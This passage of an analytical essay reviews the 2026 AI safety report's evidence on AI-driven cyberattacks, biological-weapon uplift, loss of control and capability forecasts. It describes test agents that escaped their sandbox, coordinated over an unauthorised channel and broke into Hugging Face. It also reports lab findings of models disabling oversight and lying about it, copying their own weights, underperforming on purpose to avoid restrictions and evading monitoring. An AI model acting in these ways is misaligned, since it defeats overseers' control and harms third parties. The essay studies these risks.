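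The number of attacks in which attackers used AI doesn't show how many attacks AI caused. Suppose there were 1,000 attacks last year and 1,300 this year, and attackers used AI in 400 of this year's. If all 400 would have happened anyway with ordinary tools, AI added none, and the increase has some other cause. If none of the 400 would have happened without AI, there would have been only 900 attacks this year, fewer than last year.

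The totals are also unreliable, because better detection makes attacks appear more frequent. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, Google recorded at least 8 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no fix yet) a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. The increase may have occurred because attackers used AI to find more flaws, because defenders used it to notice more attacks, or both.

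Comparing attacks on different types of target would be more informative. AI systems have been particularly good at finding flaws in publicly available code, and their results don't transfer reliably to software whose code attackers can't read. If attacks on public code rose much faster than attacks on other software after a more capable model came out, AI would be a more likely cause. The comparison would still be imperfect, because attackers might have switched from one type of target to the other.

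The Report is not entirely consistent about whether AI has increased the scale of cyberattacks. The summary at the start of the cyberattack section says it is uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale of attacks. A few pages later, the Report states that AI "is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale" and that only its exact impact on attack frequency remains unknown. This may mean that AI makes individual attacks bigger without necessarily affecting the total. The Report also rates AI's likely contribution to several kinds of attack, including phishing, but the two passages could still give readers different ideas of how much researchers know.

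### The Hugging Face break-in

The Report was clearer about fully autonomous attacks, stating that attacks carried out by AI from beginning to end "have not been reported". This statement covered reports published up to December 2025 and did not mean that such attacks were impossible. Bengio and colleagues explained that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks because they lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from simple errors.

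The closest case at the time was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers used its Claude model. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Humans still stepped in at four to six critical points per target, according to HSToday's *Chinese State Hackers Weaponized AI to Launch Dozens of Autonomous Cyberattacks*. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* quotes the security analyst Michal Wozniak, who considered the episode exaggerated.

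In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an unreleased one, with fewer safeguards than its public products. The AI agents were supposed to stay cut off from the internet, but they gained access and, over several days, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the event a "warning shot" and says that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed".

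*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account by staff of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents' written reasoning included statements that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

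This is hard to describe as anything other than an autonomous attack. OpenAI's staff had given the agents hacking tasks, but no human chose Hugging Face as the target or approved the steps. The length of the attack also undermines the Report's explanation of why such attacks had not happened. Together, the agents did things that Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done alone. However, one success by hundreds of agents doesn't show that AI can carry out such attacks reliably.

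The evidence that the break-in happened is strong. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, so the victim's account didn't depend on OpenAI's. The evidence about why it happened is weaker, because both explanations depend on interpreting what the agents wrote. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' attempts to look up solutions.

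The outside investigation also had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at events between 7 and 13 July. They had to rely on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although the investigators say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's technical report, so the claim in it that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe rests on the company's word.

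The incident also shows that when events "have not been reported", it may be because nobody noticed them or spoke up. OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, the public might have learned much less, or learned it much later.

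The Hugging Face break-in may not have been the first autonomous attack to become public. Earlier in July, the security company Sysdig described an extortion attack that it said an AI agent had run without human direction. Shivam's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape* reports that the agent recovered from a failed login in only 31 seconds, which makes a human operator unlikely. However, Mreža's *AI prvi put samostalno izvela ransomware napad*, a Croatian article on the case, noted that nobody had independently confirmed the findings.

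The Sysdig case also raises the question of whether an attack must achieve its purpose to count as complete. The agent destroyed data and demanded a ransom, but it had not saved the key needed to restore the files, and the payment address was a placeholder, according to The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack*. The attack therefore could not have worked as extortion. By OpenAI's account, the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't improve their test scores by doing so. A definition that requires success would exclude both cases, though the distinction would matter little to the victims.

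Neither case settles whether criminals can profitably run autonomous attacks. More relevant evidence came later in 2026, when Google found a server on which a criminal's AI system looked for software flaws and exploited them without human intervention. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Anthropic, Sysdig and Google each described their case as a first of some kind. Sysdig and Google sell security services, so they have a commercial reason to stress the threat, although this doesn't make their findings wrong.

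The Hugging Face case fits poorly into the Report's categories. The Report classifies cyberattacks as malicious use, but nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. The incident was closer to a malfunction, though not a loss of control in the Report's sense, since OpenAI was able to stop the agents. A database that lists only criminal uses of AI would omit it.

For the same reason, its cause is unusually clear. In most AI-assisted attacks, a human attacker might have gone ahead without AI. Here there was no human attacker, so the attack would not have happened without the agents. However, this case does not help estimate how many criminal attacks would have happened without AI.

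## Harms that have not happened

Bengio and colleagues describe no biological attack that depended on AI and no AI system that permanently escaped human control. They cover both risks because the harm could be enormous, but they have to judge the risks from test scores, experiments and arguments about future systems. The evidence on biological weapons is more direct, because researchers can measure how much AI helps a person in a laboratory. For loss of control, experts don't yet agree on which capabilities a dangerous system would need.

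### From a test score to a weapon

In its discussion of biological weapons, the 2026 Report cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, or working out why they had gone wrong. The 94% is the share of experts that o3 beat, not the share of questions it answered correctly. A model could rank that high while getting fewer than half of the answers right, if most of the experts did even worse.

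Several steps separate this result from a weapon. A novice would have to ask the right questions, recognise bad answers and carry out the good ones by hand. They would also have to obtain materials and equipment, produce enough of the pathogen and find a way to release it.

A good test score doesn't guarantee even the first of these steps. Bengio reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 60 to 75% of questions relevant to biological weapons, yet a range of models did not significantly improve on plans that people made with the internet alone. OpenAI's o1 did better, with evaluators rating its plans above those of experts with PhDs 72% of the time, but OpenAI did not assess how useful the model was to novices.

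An uplift study can answer that question by comparing how well people do a task with AI and with a baseline such as internet access alone. Such studies are hard to run on weapons-related tasks because they could break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and the published results could help an attacker. Researchers therefore often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and must then argue that the result would hold for the real task.

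The results were mixed when the writers finished the 2026 Report. Most earlier studies found little or no effect, but their samples were small and their participants may not have resembled real attackers. A newer study, which Anthropic reported with its Claude Opus 4 model, found that AI without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues call this a "real-world uplift study", which overstates how realistic substitute tasks are, but they add that larger studies need to confirm the result.

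Even a perfect uplift study could not determine the size of the risk. Suppose 10 people try to build a weapon and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.01. If AI doubles each person's chance, that number rises to 0.02. If AI also makes the project look feasible enough that 100 people try, it rises to 0.2. An uplift study could detect the doubling but not the 90 extra attempts. Much of what governments know about potential attackers is also secret.

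### How the wording on biological weapons changed

| Subject | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI compared with experts | o1's plans rated above those of PhD experts 72% of the time | o3 better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting |
| Help for novices | "practical utility for novices remains uncertain" | evidence of real-world uplift "is mixed" |
| Practical barriers | expertise and resources "remain necessary barriers" | their effect "remains difficult to assess" |
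| Developers' judgment | one company raised its rating from "low" to "medium" | several "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices |

The 2026 edition is less reassuring about practical barriers. In 2025, Bengio stated as fact that building and using such a weapon took significant expertise, materials and skilled physical work. The 2026 edition attributes the claim that these barriers still pose significant challenges for novices to "some experts". Most of the new evidence between the two was about AI systems' knowledge, which doesn't supply equipment or regulated materials. The wording may have changed more because the writers grew doubtful than because of new findings about the barriers.

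The report's wording about novices became more careful. In 2025, Bengio wrote that growing evidence showed AI "lowering some barriers" for novices and experts, although he acknowledged in the same section that nobody had published tests of how well novices do laboratory work with AI's help. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues attributed a similar claim to some experts, who think AI makes weapons development "somewhat easier" than internet access alone does.

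The evidence of danger had grown stronger for the first step, but there was still little evidence about whether a novice could turn good advice into finished laboratory work. A reader who compared only the test scores would therefore overestimate how much the evidence had grown.

### What "could not rule out" means

The developers that added safeguards in 2025, such as filters on users' questions and the models' answers, did so because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. The developers had not shown that the models were safe, but they had not found them to be dangerous either, and they may have lacked the tests needed to settle the question.

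How informative the statement is therefore depends on the tests behind it. A developer that ran no tests could truthfully say that it couldn't rule out the danger, and so could one that ran ten demanding tests and got unclear results, though the second developer's statement would be much more informative. Outsiders often can't tell these cases apart because, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers report their results in varying detail and sometimes withhold them as too sensitive.

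The developers' positions also differed. OpenAI described its safeguards as precautionary and said it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic had not found definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant capability threshold, but could not rule out finding it with further testing. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning alert, which is a positive result, but for a level below the one the company considers critical.

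Small changes in wording matter here too. In their list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that developers could not rule out that models would "meaningfully help" novices. In the executive summary, they write that the models "could assist" novices, without "meaningfully". This version sounds more alarming but is a weaker claim, because no developer could ever rule out that a model could assist a novice, as a good textbook also does.

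The statement is still some evidence that the models had become more capable. OpenAI had rated o1 a "medium" risk, and in 2025 it activated the safeguards for its "high" category for the first time. Tests that had once given developers some reassurance no longer did. Bengio anticipated this in the 2025 Report, writing that rapid progress on tests made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks" from the next models. This evidence shows the direction of change, but not how much the models would help a novice.

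Adding filters was a reasonable precaution, but officials shouldn't treat the filters as further evidence of danger. The developers added them because they were uncertain about the danger, so citing the filters as proof counts the same uncertainty twice.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Two weeks after the 2026 Report came out, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest randomised trial so far of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. It appears to be the study that Bengio and colleagues had listed as unfinished, since the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, helped fund it.

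The researchers assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence consisted of keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from.

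Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This interval includes both 1, which would mean AI has no effect, and 2, which would mean AI doubles the success rate, so the result is compatible with either.

The interval is wide because very few participants finished. If three more people with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 1.4 instead of 0.79. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and skilled forecasters surveyed separately predicted 12% and 27%. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to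 about 12%.

The researchers then combined the results from all five tasks in the trial, which also included measuring liquids and measuring genetic material. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one above but comes from a different calculation.) If 20% of novices would succeed at a task without AI, the estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with it, with an interval from about 15% to 52%.

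This second analysis suggests that AI probably helped, with an 85.5% probability that the ratio was above 1. But the researchers added it after the fact to deal with the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. The same model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the whole three-part sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the 1.42 should not be multiplied across the three parts.

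About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days earlier. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

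The trial is evidence against a very large effect. If the models had made novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task, results like these would have been very unlikely. But the trial does not establish that AI gives novices no help in the laboratory, or that it makes them 40% more successful.

Under GRADE, the trial's evidence would start at high certainty. A reviewer asking only whether these models helped novices with these tasks would lower the rating one or two levels for imprecision. A reviewer asking whether today's AI makes a biological attack more likely would lower it further for indirectness, probably to very low.

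Much of that indirectness comes from the models, which dated from mid-2025. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the study ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since later models and specialised biology tools may make fewer errors and people may get better at using them. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so the tasks were easier than a real project would be.

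The trial is nevertheless unusually relevant to "could not rule out", because Claude Opus 4, one of the models that prompted that statement, was available from the first day. The trial was larger and more realistic than any earlier experiment, yet it still could not rule out that AI doubled a novice's chance of success. Hong and colleagues point out that the field has not agreed on whether a doubling counts as meaningful help. If "meaningful" meant a tenfold increase, the trial would be strong evidence against it for these models and tasks. Developers could make their statements much more informative by saying how large an effect they were unable to exclude.

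### What the Report claims about loss of control

The 2026 Report's section on loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for this to happen. The systems would need sufficient capabilities, they would need a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully, and people would have to deploy them where they could do damage, for example with access to power grids or the authority to make payments.

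Both editions conclude that current systems lack the necessary capabilities. In 2025, Bengio reported a "broad consensus" on this. The 2026 executive summary states it as fact without mentioning the consensus, which is too strong if the consensus had weakened by then.

The 2026 edition gives reasons for the judgment. AI agents fail at longer tasks, lose track of their progress and often can't adapt to unexpected obstacles. In tests of whether models could copy themselves to new computers, they could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. A system would also have to combine many such abilities over a long period, and Bengio and colleagues judge that current systems cannot.

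These reasons are good evidence about the systems researchers had tested by late 2025, but they can't establish how far away the danger is, because experts don't agree on which combination of capabilities would be enough to cause it.

Experts disagree much more about the future. In 2025, Bengio described three groups: experts who thought loss of control within the next several years was implausible, experts who thought it was likely, and experts who gave it a modest likelihood but thought its severity justified attention. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described only two groups, those who find such scenarios implausible and those who find them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention". The second group could include someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 80%. The 2026 wording also gives no time period, so two experts could seem to disagree when one is thinking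 about 2030 and the other about 2100.

On the scale used in climate science, the claim that systems in late 2025 could not cause a loss of control might rate "medium evidence, high agreement", assuming the earlier consensus still held. Any claim about the likelihood of a future loss of control would rate "limited evidence, low agreement". A single grade for the whole risk would therefore be misleading.

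### What laboratory behaviour can show

Researchers have seen AI models do some of the things people worry about. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In the same study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to a new server when it had the chance. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

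One such result is enough to show that a current model can disable an oversight system. It doesn't show how often models do so in ordinary use, because the researchers chose a situation likely to produce the behaviour. They told the model to achieve a goal at all costs, which few customers do. The result also doesn't show that the model has a lasting goal of its own, since it may just have been following a badly worded instruction.

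Drawing conclusions about future systems is even harder. Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to determine how today's behaviour would carry over to more capable systems. They note that more capable systems are sometimes better at finding behaviour that earns a reward without doing what their developers wanted. They also note that training with human feedback has greatly reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive answers, and that AI can help people give more accurate feedback.

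Some researchers try to fill this gap with mathematics. They argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can interfere. An AI system whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Researchers have concluded from mathematical models of this kind that most goals a capable system could pick up in training would lead it to undermine human control.

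The word "most" depends on the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any possible goal, which Bengio criticises. Suppose 90 of 100 possible goals would lead a system to resist control. The chance of such a goal is 90% if all are equally likely, but 1% if training produces one of the other 10 goals 99% of the time. The mathematics explains why a system might resist control, but only studies of how training works can show how likely that is. The 2026 section on loss of control is easier to read because it doesn't discuss these mathematical models, but it leaves out one of the main arguments for concern.

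### When a model recognises the test

Because AI models can often distinguish a test from real use, a reassuring test result is less informative than it looks.

A made-up example shows how much weaker the evidence from a passed test becomes when models can recognise the test. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous tendency, and a test exposes 90% of models with that tendency and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it has the tendency falls to about 1%. Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test half of the time and always behave well when they do. The test then exposes only 45% of them, so a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%.

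Experiments provide some support for the concern. In some settings, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising such behaviour in training can produce models that evade monitoring instead of doing what their developers want.

Still, a model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour. The problem is also less serious for evidence from everyday use. When an AI agent repeatedly fails at long tasks that paying customers want it to complete, it most likely can't do them. The claim that systems in late 2025 lacked the capabilities for loss of control was therefore more reliable where it rested on everyday failures than on special tests for deception or dangerous skills.

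A model that recognises a test can also produce misleadingly alarming results. If it treats an artificial scenario as a game, it might do something it would not do in a real company. But researchers can follow up an alarming result by changing the scenario and checking whether the behaviour continues. A reassuring result gets less scrutiny, and developers may already have released the model by the time anyone learns that the result was wrong.

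### Whether the 2026 incidents count

The Hugging Face break-in was not a loss of control by the definition above, since OpenAI was able to stop the agents. It also doesn't meet the executive summary's slightly different definition, in which there is "no clear path to regaining control". The extortion attack and the criminal's hacking system that security companies described in 2026 are further from a loss of control, since people had presumably set those systems up to attack and could turn them off.

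The break-in weakens two of the reasons Bengio and colleagues gave for thinking the risk was distant: that AI could not yet operate by itself for long periods, and that researchers had seen the relevant capabilities only in rudimentary forms in specific laboratory settings. But it provides no evidence that AI can survive a determined attempt to shut it down, which a permanent loss of control would require.

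The incident also exposes a weakness in the definition. People can't be sure that a loss of control is irreversible until they have tried to reverse it. An agent stopped within a minute and one that stays out of control for several days both fall outside the definition, although the second is much more worrying. The 2026 Report treats current failures separately from loss of control, so near misses may not affect how it grades the risk.

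The report could keep its definition and still record how long each incident went unnoticed, how long it took to stop and what stopping it cost. If these figures rose from year to year, governments would have a warning based on real events. The figures would be better evidence than another argument about whether a catastrophe is plausible, though they would not give its probability.

### Whether severity is standing in for evidence

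Sceptics object that loss of control gets so much attention because the imagined harm is so large, rather than because the evidence is strong. The Report's wording is open to this objection, because Bengio and colleagues describe a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", and that phrase could apply to almost any sufficiently frightening scenario. Some sceptics think AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

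The severity of a loss of control is also uncertain. In 2025, Bengio acknowledged that researchers had described the paths from loss of control to catastrophe "only in broad strokes". He also pointed out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. Several hundred AI researchers and developers have signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This shows that many informed people are worried, but the statement gives no probability and doesn't explain how extinction would happen. The 2026 section leaves out the comparison with viruses but lists the lack of detailed threat models as a gap in the evidence.

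The reply is that severity affects what people should do about a risk, even though it doesn't make the risk more likely. A homeowner can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Preparation may also take years. Bengio argues that if AI progress is extremely rapid and AI systems often hide their faults, governments that wait until the danger is clear may not have enough time to prepare.

This reply is sound, but it doesn't justify every measure. An insurer knows roughly how often houses burn down and can set a sensible price, whereas nobody has a comparable figure for loss of control. The reply therefore supports measures that impose little burden, such as incident reporting, much better than it supports a long ban on new models.

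The objection is a fair criticism of how the Report presents this risk. The 2026 edition gives no probability, time period or estimate of how many experts hold each view, so readers are most likely to remember the possible extinction of humanity. The objection is mistaken, however, if it means that governments should ignore severe risks until someone has measured them.

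## Forecasts, scenarios and evidence that goes out of date

The 2026 Report gives no probability for a loss of control, but it does forecast what AI systems will be able to do by 2030. It extends past trends, quotes probabilities from forecasters and presents four scenarios from the OECD. The 2025 Report had much less of this. It described possible progress in words, from slow to extremely rapid, without forecasters' probabilities or worked-out scenarios.

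A trend shows where AI will be if it continues, a probability shows how likely someone thinks an outcome is, and a scenario describes a future that a government might have to deal with.

### Extending a trend

The main extrapolation in the 2026 Report comes from research by Thomas Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR. They timed skilled people on software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and estimated how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. An agent's "time horizon" at 80% is the length of task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

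The best agents could complete tasks lasting about 30 minutes, and that length had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. Bengio and colleagues write that if this continues, AI systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030.

The arithmetic gives larger numbers for 2030 than most readers would expect from "several days". Starting from 30 minutes in August 2025, doubling every seven months gives about 2 hours 40 minutes at the start of 2027, 95 hours at the start of 2030 and 280 hours at the end of 2030. The last two figures are about 12 and 35 eight-hour working days.

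The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the time horizon doubled every four months instead of seven, it would reach almost 4,900 hours at the start of 2030, or nearly two and a half years of full-time work. Even a small error in the rate would greatly affect a plan for 2030, though it would matter little for next year's plan.

A trend is useful to an official who needs a default expectation, for example when deciding how soon to replace a test that will become too easy for AI models. But it predicts future progress only if it continues, and Bengio and colleagues don't say how likely that is. Much of the past improvement came from rapid growth in computing power, which could slow if investors lose patience.

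Bengio and colleagues also warn that the tasks are tidier than real software work, which involves incomplete information and coordination with others. An 80% success rate is too low for many jobs. If a project consists of five such tasks that must all succeed, an agent with independent errors would finish it only about 33% of the time.

Some of the Report's other extrapolations are hard to use because the numbers don't match. In its summary of the section on future capabilities, the Report says that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. It later says that, at the current rate of growth, computing power could be roughly 3,000 times today's level. Fivefold annual growth gives a 125-fold increase after three years and about a 3,000-fold increase after five, so the two figures may have different starting points, but the Report doesn't explain the difference.

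The Report also says that better algorithms could reduce the computing power needed for a given capability 10- to 100-fold by 2030, if progress continues at the upper end of current estimates. The upper end is a sixfold reduction each year, which would compound to about 1,300-fold after four years. A 10- to 100-fold reduction is closer to what a twofold or threefold reduction each year would produce.

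### Asking forecasters

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the pilot study, a survey on whether AI could make six years of progress in two. METR (2025) reports that 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters took part, and that the two-year period had to fall before 2029.

The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

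METR's account confirms that the Report's figure of 18% is the superforecasters' median, up from 8%, for a scenario in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The experts' median in the same scenario was 20.5%, almost unchanged from 20%. The two groups therefore nearly agree once they assume that AI can do such projects, but only the superforecasters' median rises substantially. Success on month-long projects would be an important warning sign for an official who shares the superforecasters' doubts, but much less informative for one who shares the experts' view.

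The Report also leaves out the survey's largest disagreement. METR and its partners asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. For every event, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold acceleration in AI progress. A government probably cares more about such consequences than about effective compute.

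With so few people, even the medians can change a lot if one person is missing. Suppose eight experts had answered 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 30%, 60% and 80%. The median would be 20%, but leaving out the person who said 25% would lower it to 15%, and leaving out the person who said 15% would raise it to 25%. METR calls the results suggestive and says the eight experts don't represent AI experts in general. Bengio and colleagues call it a pilot study, but they don't give the number of participants.

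The Report's forecast about mathematics comes from a much larger group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations who answer monthly surveys for the Forecasting Research Institute. For one question, they predicted the best score by an AI model on the first three difficulty tiers of FrontierMath, a set of hard, unpublished problems that Epoch AI maintains.

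Each person gave a middle estimate, a low estimate that they thought the score had a 25% chance of falling below, and a high estimate that they thought it had a 25% chance of exceeding. The table shows the median answer to each question.

| Date | Experts' low estimate | Experts' middle estimate | Experts' high estimate | Public's middle estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | 23% | 31% | 41% | 27% |
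| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | 38% |
| End of 2030 | 52% | 75% | 93% | 50% |

The 2026 Report gives only the experts' middle estimates for 2027 and 2030, as scores that AI has a 50% chance of reaching. Without the low and high estimates, readers can't tell that the experts thought AI could quite possibly score above 70% by the end of 2027.

Bengio and colleagues also describe the problems as "undergraduate-level". According to Murphy and colleagues, that description fits only the easiest quarter, which resemble advanced undergraduate or olympiad problems. Half of the problems require a serious graduate-level background, and the remaining quarter an expert in the relevant specialism. The Report's description therefore makes the predicted achievement sound much less impressive than it would be.

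### Four scenarios without probabilities

The OECD's scenarios come from Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which came out on the same day as the 2026 Report. In the Report's version, they lead to four different situations in 2030:

- **Progress stalls.** AI quickly does a range of tasks that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of human support.
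- **Progress slows.** AI is a useful assistant that can operate a computer and correct some of its own errors, but it has no robust ability to learn new skills.
- **Progress continues.** AI is like an expert collaborator and can complete many professional tasks on a computer that take a person a month.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals with little supervision, although robots mostly lag behind.

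Each scenario comes with a historical comparison. Stalled progress resembles the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off, while accelerating progress resembles the improvement in DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020. The comparisons show that past technologies have followed each of these paths, but they don't show which one AI will follow.

The "progress continues" scenario roughly agrees with the trend in software tasks, though it seems more optimistic about AI's abilities because it mentions month-long tasks where the Report's extrapolation mentions days. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it would reach a working month of about 167 hours in the middle of 2030. Readers would need to do this calculation themselves to see that the two agree.

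The Report describes all four scenarios as "plausible" and gives none a probability. Scenarios are normally used this way. *AI Scenarios 2030*, by the UK government's science office, GO-Science, describes its own set as tools for stress-testing policy rather than as predictions. An education ministry, for example, could ask whether a new computing curriculum would still make sense in each of the four futures. If it would fail badly in one, the ministry has learned something useful without knowing how likely that future is.

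Scenarios are much less useful for deciding how much to spend. Suppose a government is considering an emergency team that costs 10 and would prevent losses of 50, but only if progress accelerates. The team is worth having if the probability of acceleration is 25%, which makes the expected saving 12.5, but not if it is 10%, which makes the expected saving 5. A scenario described only as "plausible" could have either probability. Presenting four scenarios at similar length may also encourage readers to give each a 25% chance, which nobody has claimed.

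Probabilities for similar scenarios were available. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel how likely slow, moderate and rapid progress were by 2030. The average expert gave a 28% chance to slow progress, with AI staying close to its 2025 abilities, 49% to moderate progress, and 23% to rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans in most fields. These definitions differ from the OECD's, so the probabilities don't transfer directly. But the Report could have printed them alongside the scenarios to show readers that experts considered neither extreme negligible.

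### Comparing the forecasts with what happened

The Report's trend put the time horizon for software tasks at about 73 minutes in May 2026 and three hours in early 2027. METR recorded 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, about nine months ahead of the trend. If the August 2025 and May 2026 measurements are comparable, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months between them, twice as fast as the Report's trend.

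In January 2026, METR moved to a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which includes more long ones. In March, it corrected its statistical method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR's time horizon estimates from before and after these changes aren't fully comparable, and changing the tasks can change a model's score even though the model is the same.

The change probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Suppose the new tasks alone would have raised the August 2025 figure by half, from 30 minutes to 45. The horizon would still have quadrupled in nine months, doubling about every four and a half months. The seven-month trend would have held only if the August figure on the new tasks had been about 76 minutes.

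FrontierMath scores have also risen faster than the experts expected. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports, based on Epoch AI's data, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers in mid-2026. This is well above the experts' high estimate for the end of 2027 and between their middle and high estimates for the end of 2030.

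The problems in this benchmark had also changed. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The following month, it released a corrected set (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026), which addressed errors in 42% of all problems, counting a harder fourth tier. Claude Fable 5's score of 87% is on the corrected set.

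The experts' forecast covered the original problems. Under the panel's rules, if Epoch AI changes the problems, the Forecasting Research Institute will try to have models tested on the April 2025 version. This could produce a very different result.

Suppose a third of the original problems have a wrong official answer, so a model gets no credit for solving them correctly. A model that solves 87% of sound problems would then score about 58% on the original set, just above the forecast for the end of 2027. If 42% of the problems have wrong answers, the same model would score about 50%, still short of the forecast. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because some errors may not affect a model's score.

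In the first case, even a perfect mathematician would score only about 67%. The forecast of 75% by the end of 2030 could therefore be too high even though AI had become better at mathematics much sooner than the experts expected. The forecasters did not know how many of the test's problems were faulty.

The forecast that AI will make six years of progress in two is unresolved and may be difficult to settle even in 2029. Measuring effective compute requires judging when two very different models have "the same performance". The survey relied on an imagined panel of experts who would compare the economic value of models, and such a panel might disagree about whether the acceleration had happened.

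### What a few misses can show

Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. One event can't show whether they are well calibrated. If AI progress accelerates threefold before 2029, the superforecasters who gave this an 8% chance could still be well calibrated, because events with an 8% chance sometimes happen.

The outcome would be only weak evidence about which group was closer. An acceleration would favour the experts' 20% over the superforecasters' 8% by 2.5 to 1. If there is no acceleration, that would favour the superforecasters by 92 to 80, or 1.15 to 1.

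A middle estimate should be too low about half the time, so two estimates that are both too low are weak evidence of bias. If the two were independent, this would happen by chance a quarter of the time. If 16 or more of 20 independent estimates were too low, that would be much stronger evidence, because it would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.
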